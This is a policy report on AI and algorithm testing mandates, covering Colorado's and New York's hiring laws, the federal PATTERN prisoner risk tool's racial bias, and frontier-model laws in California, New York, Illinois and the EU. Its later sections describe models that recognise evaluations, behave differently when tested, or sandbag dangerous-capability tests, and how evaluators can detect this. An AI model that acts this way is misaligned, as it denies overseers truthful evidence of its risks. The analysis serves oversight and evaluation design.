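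Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the state's AI Act from February to June 2026, and legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in a special session in August 2025. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. The state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce it until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The bill had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court delays it.

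The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the impact assessments. It requires a company to tell people before it uses AI to influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the AI's role in it. The person can then ask which tool and version the company used, correct wrong data, and ask for a human to reconsider "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the relevant evidence and may not simply accept the software's answer.

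Developers must tell customers about a system's "known limitations" and known risks, but this duty doesn't require them to look for any. A developer that has never compared error rates between groups may have no gap to disclose, so the duty could discourage some testing, although customers can refuse to buy a product whose developer hasn't tested it.

Colorado law retains few testing requirements outside this act. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's privacy rules require some companies that profile people to state whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. A company can comply by stating that no one has. Insurers still have a separate duty to test, but there are still no rules for that testing.

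The repeal removed less testing than it may seem to, because some companies might have completed their impact assessments without measuring much. But they would at least have had to examine their systems every year and keep a record that an investigator could later compare with what happened.

The new act avoids two of the problems in New York. It covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An employer that gives a score the same weight as an interview would be exempt in New York but probably covered in Colorado. Rejected applicants in Colorado should also learn that software played a part, which will give them grounds for a complaint. If New York added Colorado's definition and rejection notices to its own audits, far more employers would have to publish results, and applicants could more easily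 tell when an employer had not.

### The European delay

The EU's AI Act classes most hiring software as high-risk, and the duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, describes a 16-month delay that would move the date to December 2027. Vendors of hiring tools can generally do the required pre-sale assessment themselves, without an outside auditor.

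The EU's delay could lead to better testing if the EU used the time to write technical standards, because a vendor can't easily show that its system is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. But Colorado also postponed its act before repealing it, and companies that expect further changes have less reason to start testing now.

### Proposals to change New York's law

In 2024, state legislators tried to close the biggest gap in Local Law 144. New York State Assembly's *NY A09315* (2024) would have barred employers from using an automated employment decision tool without an impact assessment in the past year. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, several state proposals would also have removed the exemption for employers that give human managers the leading role, and would have let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.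 The official record, New York State Assembly's *A9315B* (2024), shows that A09315 passed through two committees and reached a third, Ways and Means. It did not become law.

The city's more recent proposals are narrower. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), which Council Member Julie Won introduced in May, would create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would run an online complaint portal, warn the public about harmful uses of AI, and recommend enforcement actions and new rules. The bill went to a committee and had seven sponsors by late May, according to Hoodline.

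A single portal would prevent the misrouted calls that the comptroller's staff found, but it would not help applicants who don't know that software rejected them. The bill's summary doesn't mention looking for violations when no one has complained. It also refers only to "consumer protection laws", so the council should make clear that the office can handle complaints from job applicants.

The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study relies on voluntary surveys, employers that publish no audits will probably not respond.

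### Objections from business and civil rights groups

Business critics of Colorado's 2024 act said it was too complex and too costly to follow. Governor Polis partly agreed when he signed it. He called it a "complex compliance regime", said the legislature should simplify it, and worried that each state would write its own rules. The cost argument is stronger against Colorado's risk programmes than against New York's audit, which is a short calculation once someone has extracted the records.

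The objection to a patchwork of state laws is partly right. An employer that hires in several places may need a bias audit for New York City, yearly figures on race for Illinois, and explanations of individual rejections for Colorado. But states could reduce this burden by accepting the same test. If their laws defined the groups and the tools in the same way, an employer could use one set of records to calculate impact ratios for several states.

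Businesses have also complained that these laws are vague about which software they cover. In October 2022 one commenter asked the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition and give more examples of tools outside the law. Civil rights groups instead wanted a broader definition. The research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the draft rules covered too few tools. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2023) said the law already "falls far short" of full protection and that the rules would weaken it further.

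The final rules gave businesses a narrow but unclear definition, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* also criticises how much the rules leave to companies' judgement. Covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, as *Null Compliance* recommends, would give businesses more certainty and civil rights groups a wider scope. It would also make enforcement cheaper, because officials could check what the software does without finding out how much weight each recruiter gives it.

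Civil rights advocates also want people to be able to sue, so that enforcement doesn't depend on one agency's budget. Colorado's new act doesn't allow this, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. People can still sue over discrimination under other laws. Businesses fear that private lawsuits would punish honest mistakes. A right to sue over bad results could also make employers more reluctant to publish them. A right to sue only over a missing audit or notice would encourage employers to publish, because they could avoid the lawsuit by doing so.

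## Do test results lead to changes in the systems?

Test results have led to changes in PATTERN, the US federal prison risk tool, but mainly where reviewers found clear mistakes. In the first yearly review, in January 2021, they found scoring errors, and the Justice Department rebuilt the tool. Later reviews found that the rebuilt tool predicts rearrest well but overstates the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The department moved the cut-off scores, which let more prisoners earn time credits faster, but it has not corrected the scores themselves. Companies have also dropped or changed hiring tools after testing them, but the best-known cases came before New York's law. When an employer quietly drops a bad tool, outsiders can find little evidence of it.

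### How PATTERN scores prisoners

PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) adds up points for up to 15 facts about a prisoner. The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses two versions for men and two for women. In each pair, one version predicts "general" recidivism, meaning a return to federal custody or a new arrest within three years of release, not counting traffic offences other than driving under the influence. The other predicts an arrest for a violent act.

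The scoring guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) lists the points for each fact about a prisoner. On the general tool for men, being under 26 adds 35 points and a long criminal record adds as many as 40, while completing 11 or more courses subtracts 12. A total of 5 or less means minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium, and 55 or more high. A prisoner's overall risk level is the higher of the levels on the general and violent tools.

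A man of 28 with five criminal history points, a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem and one old disciplinary report scores 43, which is medium risk. He gets 28 points for his age, 16 for his record and 1 for the report, and loses 2 for the diploma. Completing two courses would take off another 6 points and make him low risk. Turning 30 would also make him low risk, because it takes off 7 points. Among men released in fiscal 2019, age accounted for about a third of the average fall in general scores during their time in prison.

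The line between low and medium risk matters most because it affects how soon people can leave prison. According to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, eligible prisoners earn credits toward an earlier move to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. They earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in good standing, or 15 if they are at minimum or low risk and their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row. Over 360 days, the higher rate gives them 180 days of credit instead of 120. Prisoners at medium or high risk also have to petition the warden before they can use their credits.

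### The errors in the first version

The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the yearly reviews. They started by reading the data and code the tool's developers had used. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists what they found.

Some errors were in the published scoring sheets. For example, the violence risk tool for women gave twice as many points for a criminal record as the developers intended. These errors put 1,745 people at the wrong risk level, and the bureau reassessed them.

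The data behind the tool's weights also contained errors. The developers had meant to count the courses people completed but had counted those they took part in. They had also treated each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme. When Hester and Labrecque corrected the data and repeated the developers' calculations, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

Applying the provisional new weights to everyone in custody on November 28, 2020, moved 14,170 of 130,669 people (11%) to a different risk level. Of those, 2,893 moved from medium to low risk and 2,585 from low to medium.

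According to the first edition of the review, on January 20, 2021, the bureau would reassess all 14,170. The department soon reduced this to the 1,745 affected by the scoring sheets, because the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. It did not formally adopt the rebuilt tool, version 1.3, until April 2022, so for 15 months the bureau kept using weights that the department knew were based on faulty data. The department argued that the errors had not deprived anyone of time credits up to then, because the pandemic had interrupted most prison programmes. But the bureau had also used the scores, among other factors, to decide who could serve their sentence at home during the pandemic.

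Scoring errors by staff were even more common. When the bureau compared the risk levels staff had worked out by hand with those from a computer program, the levels differed for more than 20% of people in custody, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Staff made the most mistakes on complicated items, such as disciplinary reports and courses. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, and since then a program has drawn the facts from prison records.

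### How well the tool predicts

The reviews measure accuracy mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

For the 40,293 people released in fiscal 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019), the AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, depending on the tool and the length of the follow-up. The reviewers count anything from 0.714 as strong. The risk levels also separated people well. These are the shares of men who reoffended within three years, by their level on the general tool:

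| Risk level | Reoffended within three years |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% |
| Low | 31.4% |
| Medium | 58.9% |
| High | 77.5% |

Even so, about a third of the men at medium or high risk did not reoffend, and about a quarter of those at minimum or low risk reoffended.

A good AUC is weak evidence that a tool has no errors. The faulty version still ranked most people in roughly the right order, so its AUC for men was 0.79. Hester and Labrecque found the mistakes because they could read the code, which New York's bias auditors can seldom do.

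AUC also does not measure whether a score means the same thing for different groups. If the bureau added ten points to every Black man's score, the AUC among Black men would not change, because their scores would stay in the same order. But many of them would move from low to medium risk.

### Differential prediction by race

To compare groups, the reviewers fitted a model of this kind:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × score + c × group

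Here p is a person's chance of reoffending, and "group" is 1 for members of the group in question and 0 for white people. If c is zero, people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups. If c is negative, members of the group reoffend less often than white people with the same score, so the tool overpredicts their risk relative to white people. The reviewers then converted c into an average difference in percentage points.

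These are the results for the general tools in four sets of releases, from the reviews of December 2021 and August 2024 ("n.s." means not statistically significant):

| Group, compared with white people of the same sex and score | Fiscal 2014–15 | Fiscal 2016 | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −0.5 (n.s.) | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Hispanic men | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
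| Asian men | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −9.3 |
| Native American men | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Black women | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic women | −5.8 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Asian women | −9.2 | −4.0 (n.s.) | −3.8 (n.s.) | −9.9 (n.s.) |
| Native American women | +12.2 | +11.8 | +13.0 | +11.1 |

If half of the white men with a certain score reoffend, roughly 43% of Black men with that score do, going by the fiscal 2019 figure. By contrast, the tool underpredicts risk for Native Americans. The National Institute of Justice suggests that missing records may contribute to this, because until recently tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest data to the national system.

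These averages understate the gap where it matters most, at the line between low and medium risk. Among women released in fiscal 2014–15, white women with a score at that line had a 54% chance of reoffending, and Black and Hispanic women about 44%.

For Black men, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6.6 points in releases four or five years apart. The reviewers think changes in arrest rates may have contributed. But this can't fully explain the gap for Black women, which was already in the data the developers used to build the tool.

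The violent tools err in the opposite direction for Black people. Black men released in fiscal 2019 were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent act. This complicates any correction, because a prisoner's level is the higher of the general and violent levels. A version accurate for every group on both tools would lower some Black men's general level but raise others' violent level.

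### The new cut-off scores

In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the highest score that counts as low risk on the general tools, from 34 to 38 for women. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) explains that this was meant to let more people earn the extra credits and to narrow racial gaps in who qualified, while still protecting the public. The gaps narrowed for every group except Hispanic women, whose ratio stayed the same.

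Moving the line has a cost, as with the threshold in face recognition. The reviews show this if one compares men released in fiscal 2017, whom the reviewers sorted by the old cut-offs, with those released in fiscal 2019, whom they sorted by the new ones:

| General tool | Non-reoffenders placed at medium or high risk | Reoffenders placed at minimum or low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black men, old cut-offs | 50% | 14% |
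| Black men, new cut-offs | 41% | 23% |
| White men, old cut-offs | 24% | 28% |
| White men, new cut-offs | 19% | 37% |

The comparison is rough because the two groups of men differ in other ways too. But with the tool as it is now, far fewer people who would not have reoffended miss out on the faster credits, and more people who do reoffend receive them. Black men who do not reoffend are still about twice as likely as white men who do not reoffend to be rated medium or high risk.

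The new cut-offs did not change anyone's score, so the differential prediction remains, as the department acknowledged at the time. It consulted eight experts in 2022, heard from advocates and researchers at two meetings that September, and added a statistician to the review team in 2023. GAO reported in January 2026 that the researchers were still working on ways to reduce the bias.

### Why the scores have not changed

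One obstacle is that the tool predicts new arrests. In the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), Marissa Gerchick and Brandon Buskey of the ACLU argue that arrests reflect where and whom the police choose to search as much as who commits crimes. Many arrests never lead to a conviction. They want the tool to predict new convictions instead. The Justice Department had rejected this in 2020 because it lacked the data and because counting arrests makes its figures comparable with those of other federal agencies.

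The bureau has since changed its position somewhat. In September 2023 it announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect reconviction data. More than two years later, GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether the bureau could collect and use the data.

Even with those data, the gap might not shrink. Black men already have fewer new arrests than white men with the same general score. If police are also quicker to arrest Black men for the same conduct, the gap in actual offending is wider than the table shows. Using convictions would help if it led to new weights that relied less on past arrests and other records that reflect heavy policing. Convictions can also be biased, because prosecutors decide which cases to pursue.

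The department's other explanation is that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness. This is a mathematical result, and it follows from a simple identity:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

In this formula, p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of those rated medium or high risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Of the men released in fiscal 2019, 43% of the white men and 50% of the Black men reoffended within three years. If v were 0.72 and m were 0.23 for both groups, the tool's false positive rate would still be 23% for white men and 30% for Black men. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't have the same v, m and false positive rate for both.

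But this result does not justify differential prediction. A tool could in principle give the same score to people with the same risk in every group, although its false positive rates would then differ between groups. The National Institute of Justice treats differential prediction as its leading concern about PATTERN. The identity means that the department has to choose between definitions of fairness. It has largely done so, but it does not have a tool that meets the definition it chose.

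The crudest correction would be to adjust scores by race. The December 2021 review calculated that, for the general tool for men in fiscal 2014–15, the bureau would have had to subtract 1.4 points from each Black man's score and 13.5 from each Asian man's, and add 15.2 to each Native American man's. By the same method, the fiscal 2019 gap for Black men is about six points, if each point still raises the odds of reoffending by about 6%. A man can take that many points off his score by completing two or three courses. This adjustment would be very hard to defend in court, however, because the US Constitution allows the government to treat people differently by race only in narrow circumstances.

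A more practical approach is to change which factors the tool counts and how heavily. Some people the department consulted suggested giving less weight to old convictions. Only 12% of Black men released in fiscal 2019 were in the lowest category for criminal history, compared with 33% of white men, so a lower weight would probably reduce Black men's scores more. It might also make the tool less accurate. The department could publish several candidate versions, with the AUC and the racial gaps for each, so that Congress and the public could see how much less accurate a fairer version would be. In response to public comment, the developers already removed two items that were thought to worsen racial disparities, age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, before the bureau began to use PATTERN.

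### The delay between release and review

The reviews describe people who left prison before the bureau began scoring prisoners with PATTERN in January 2020. The August 2024 review covers people released by September 30, 2019, and the reviewers used old prison records to calculate what their scores would have been. No published review has therefore tested the scores the bureau gave people, or tested whether the time credits affect reoffending.

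Three years of the delay come from waiting to see who reoffends, and nearly two more from collecting and analysing the data and publishing the results. The reviewers could shorten the delay by also following more recently released people for one year. When they checked one-year and two-year results for differential prediction, they found much the same pattern as after three years. With a one-year follow-up and the same processing time, the August 2024 review could have covered people released up to September 2021, including many whom the bureau had scored with PATTERN.

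The next review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include people with real scores. It does not seem to have been published by December 2026. In January 2026, GAO described the August 2024 review as the latest, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, showed no later one. The gaps between the four published reviews were already growing, from 11 months to 15 and then 17. GAO still concluded that the department had validated the tool every year, as the law requires.

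The department must still review the tool every year, although a separate duty to report to Congress on the First Step Act ended in 2025. Congress could find out whether the department has stopped the reviews or is only late. The pandemic might be a good reason for a delay, because it disrupted policing and prison releases in 2020 and makes that year's results hard to interpret. But that would only justify interpreting the results cautiously, not skipping the review.

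Outside checks are also scarce. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn examined the tool's accuracy and racial neutrality in a 2025 journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, but two of the three are the tool's official reviewers.

The bureau has been slow to act on other findings too. GAO found that about a quarter of new prisoners got their first risk assessment after the bureau's own 28-day deadline. The bureau had planned to have software by September 2023 to keep reassessments on schedule. In December 2025 it said it would start work on this software only after replacing its main records system, which it expected to do in September 2026. The department also took until September 2024 to publish its first validation of the companion tool that identifies prisoners' needs, such as drug treatment or education. Some of that tool's assessments turned out not to measure the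 needs they were supposed to.

### California's pretrial tools

California's SB 36, a 2019 law, sets a similar duty for local agencies that use tools to help judges decide whom to release before trial. The agencies must validate each tool at least every three years, check it for bias by gender, race and ethnicity, and publish how it scores people.

Testing every three years is less frequent than testing yearly, but pretrial results arrive much sooner. Whether someone missed a court date or was arrested again is usually clear within months or a year or two, so an agency can test its tool on people it recently scored. California's approach also allows for local differences. A tool that works well in Los Angeles may not work in a rural county with different policing habits and longer journeys to court, and a single statewide test could hide this. However, a small county may have too few cases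 to measure gaps between groups.

Nearly all federal prisoners are eventually released, so reviewers can see what most of them go on to do. Pretrial tools are harder to test in this respect because judges keep some defendants in jail until trial, and nobody can learn whether those defendants would have come to court. If judges detain most people with high scores and release only those who seem unusually reliable, the tool will appear to overstate the risk of high scorers.

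### Whether audits change hiring tools

Companies have abandoned hiring tools after testing them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had given up an experimental résumé-rating program after its own staff found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". In January 2021 HireVue said it had stopped analysing applicants' faces in its video interviews. It published the results of an outside audit at the same time, but said it dropped the feature because its own research showed that facial analysis added little information beyond applicants' answers. A privacy group had also complained to federal regulators about the company.

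Neither company was responding to a mandated audit. Amazon tested a tool that it was still developing and could drop relatively easily, and HireVue gave up a feature that brought bad publicity and had little value. A New York employer whose tool has a low impact ratio is in a different position, because it already relies on the tool and the law sets no minimum ratio.

New York's published audits are poor evidence of whether vendors correct their tools, because few can be compared from one year to the next. Some auditors also help clients reduce gaps before the final audit, so the published ratio may come from an already improved tool. Reporting the first result as well as the final one would show any such improvement, but clients would have less reason to let auditors examine their tools early.

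Other mandates provide little more evidence that test results lead to changes. There is no sign that anyone has triggered Washington State's 90-day duty to correct face recognition systems, and Britain's Home Office was under no testing mandate when it bought its new police algorithm.

### Deterrence without a trace

A mandate may affect which systems companies sell and use before anyone runs an audit. Vendors may choose fairer versions of their software, and employers may decide not to buy tools whose results they would be embarrassed to publish. In at least one apparent case of deterrence, a company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York City.

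The published ratios don't show how common this is, because most of them would be high whether the law drove out the worst tools or employers kept bad results private.

Researchers could use vendors' records to separate the two. Suppose that before July 2023, employers used a vendor's scoring feature for 40% of their jobs, both in New York City and elsewhere. If a year later the share was 28% in the city and 37% elsewhere, the law probably caused about nine points of the city's 12-point fall. Researchers could then check whether the employers that switched the feature off had lower impact ratios than those that kept it. If they did, the law deterred the use of biased tools, but if the ratios were about the same, it mostly deterred employers that disliked the paperwork.

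An employer that gives up a fair tool to avoid an audit may go back to having recruiters skim résumés. Those recruiters may be more biased than the software was, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to audit them.

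## What do these laws teach about testing frontier models?

The new laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, should have less trouble with coverage than New York City's hiring law, because frontier developers are few and well known. But they share other weaknesses of the older mandates. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let each developer decide what to test. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit, mainly to check whether the developer kept its own promises. The European Union requires developers to test their models, but it too lets them choose most of the tests, and it lets them appoint the outside evaluators. Frontier models are also harder to test than hiring tools, because there is no agreed way to measure dangerous abilities and some models can tell when they are being tested.

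### What the new laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework describing how they manage "catastrophic risk". This is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act counts only incidents in which a model helps to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control.

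Under the act, each developer sets its own thresholds for what counts as a potentially catastrophic model, and must then comply with its own framework. With every new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role. But the act prescribes no test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), it only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently comply by promising light testing and carrying it out.

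An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, required a yearly independent audit of each large developer's safety protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment likewise removed that requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

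New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It mostly follows California's law, with a few stricter terms (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers must describe their methods "in detail" and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new state office can also add reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more information about tests without passing another law.

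Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the duties on frameworks and reports, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to test a model.

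The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the act by other means.

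The code's safety chapter covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits developers to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

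| Law | Must the developer test the model? | Is there an independent audit? | Who picks the tests? | Who picks the outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No set test, but it must follow its published framework and report its assessments | No | The developer | The developer, if it uses any |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | No | The developer | The developer, if it uses any |
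| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Yearly from 2028, of compliance | The developer | The developer hires and pays the auditor |
| EU, AI Act and code | Yes, before release and after major changes | No, but the code requires outside tests, with two exceptions | The developer and its outside evaluators | The developer |

### Which developers do the laws cover?

New York City employers can decide that the hiring law doesn't apply to them by giving a tool's score less weight. A frontier developer has less room to exempt itself, because the definitions depend on computing power and revenue. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

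From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement, and will publish a list of those that have filed. Developers that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Journalists could compare the list with the published frameworks and, in Illinois, the audits to see which documents are missing, as they can for the EU's large online platforms. In New York City, an employer may have published nothing for any of several reasons.

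Computing power is easy to define but only a rough guide to danger. The code's drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it so that the rules would still cover only the most advanced models. The opposite error could be more serious, because more efficient training could produce a model that has dangerous abilities but falls below the threshold. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

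The revenue limit leaves another gap. A company with $50 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a short report on the model's uses and restrictions, but doesn't need a safety framework. Lawmakers wanted to spare small companies the cost. That is easier to justify for paperwork about routine risks than for a risk of mass casualties, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. For now few small companies can afford the computing power to train a frontier model, so the gap probably matters less than the flexible scope of the hiring law.

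### How do developers measure danger?

New York City's impact ratio has many faults, but anyone with the right records can calculate it, and everyone who follows the rules uses the same formula. Frontier developers have no equivalent measure. A model's score on biology questions may measure its knowledge of biology, but not how much it would help an untrained person make a weapon. A trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model would come closer to measuring that help, but it costs more and still leaves out steps such as obtaining dangerous material.

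The US state laws let developers define their own thresholds. Developers can therefore replace a test when it becomes too easy, but they can also move a threshold that a new model is about to cross. They must publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification, so outsiders can see such a change. Outsiders will still struggle to compare two companies that use different tests.

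Writing one metric into law would create other problems. Virginia required face recognition algorithms to find 98% of true matches but set no limit on false ones. A legislature that chose a single biology test today could similarly reward models that do well on it but are dangerous in other ways. It would be better for a public institute to maintain a small set of common tests and replace them regularly. Developers would run these alongside their own, which would make some results comparable without fixing the whole method in law.

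Even when every model takes the same test, the result depends on the instructions, the software tools around the model, the time and computing power it can use, and the number of attempts it gets. For example, a model might complete 70% of a set of hacking tasks with a standard setup, but 95% when its developer adapts the instructions and tools to it.

The standard setup is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one better shows what this model can do with good support. For safety, the higher of the two scores usually matters more, because an attacker won't stick to the standard setup. But a developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards has a reason to test with a weak setup. If its framework requires extra protection for any model that completes 80% of the tasks, the developer could report only the standard result of 70% and release the model without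 that protection.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in 50. A criminal who can check whether an attempt worked, as is often possible in hacking, might try 50 times. A report that gives only the average success rate would make the model look nearly harmless.

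The EU code requires developers to give the model at least as much help during testing as a relevant attacker could, for example by adding tools, rewriting the instructions or training it further. They must also match the tools it is likely to have in normal use. The three US state laws contain no such rule, so an auditor in Illinois could find that a developer had fully followed its framework even if the framework allowed a weak test setup.

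### Can developers and models prepare for the test?

Frontier developers can choose favourable tests much as employers can choose favourable records. They can also train a model on questions that resemble the test, or on the test itself. Many benchmarks are public and end up in training data by accident. NIST avoids this in face recognition by keeping its test photographs secret. Evaluators of frontier models can write secret questions too, but they often have to send them through the developer's servers, where staff could read them.

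The EU code usefully bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. Washington State's face recognition law, by contrast, requires a tester who finds a problem to give the vendor enough data to reproduce the test. A sensible compromise for frontier models would be for evaluators to give the developer a few examples of each failure and keep the rest for a retest.

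Secret tests can still miss rare failures. If an evaluator sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would refuse all 1,000 about 5% of the time. If people sent a million similar requests, the model could comply with 3,000 of them. Ordinary requests are also a poor guide to what a determined attacker will try. Developers therefore also hire people to search for weaknesses, but the results depend on how skilled those people are and how long they have.

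A frontier model might also behave differently when it is being tested. The older mandates don't face this difficulty, since a program that scores résumés, for example, behaves the same way during a bias audit as it does in use. In 2026, developers reported in system cards, the documents they publish about each model, that models sometimes recognise an evaluation and mention this in their reasoning. The models may notice that a scenario is too neat or that a company in it doesn't exist.

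Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", the task of making safety tests deception-proof. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. An AI developer could cheat similarly, for instance by giving evaluators a safer version of a model than its customers get. A model could also produce misleading results without anyone at the company intending it.

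Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks of a certain kind but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, evaluators will see a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Adding more tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but no more accurate. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

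A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way elsewhere, and many do, but evaluators can't assume this. They can make tests more realistic, compare the results with records of real use, and check whether the model does worse when it is given signs that its answers matter. If they have access, they can also examine its written reasoning and internal activity. The code requires developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging and lists both kinds of access as ones evaluators may need. A law that allowed evaluators only to send questions and read answers would give them fewer ways to detect sandbagging.

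### What access have outside evaluators had?

Evaluators of frontier models have mostly had less information than they need, although some have had far more than New York's bias auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the main survey of their work, describes the situation in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, or could send questions to the model and read its answers. A few tested models early or saw internal documents. Participation was voluntary, and each company negotiated its own confidential contracts.

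Developers could also influence when evaluators worked, what they examined and what they published. In system cards, developers sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. Evaluators usually tested a model once, and developers often updated it afterwards without letting them test it again. Evaluators seldom examined a company's safeguards or how it made decisions about safety.

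Governments have had some of the best access to frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested some models before release, and in some cases saw the models' written reasoning and internal documents. They found safety problems that the developers fixed before release. This is better evidence that outside tests lead to corrections than anything from New York City's hiring audits, but these developers chose to cooperate, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company were required to give testers access.

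Companies have also tried other kinds of review. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Competitors have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they may be lenient because each will be tested in return.

The EU code would give outside evaluators much firmer terms. They should have enough time (at least 20 business days for most tests), enough computing power, and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with few safeguards. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), developers must provide this access for free. Testing a version with few safeguards matters because a model's refusal can hide an ability that an attacker might unlock.

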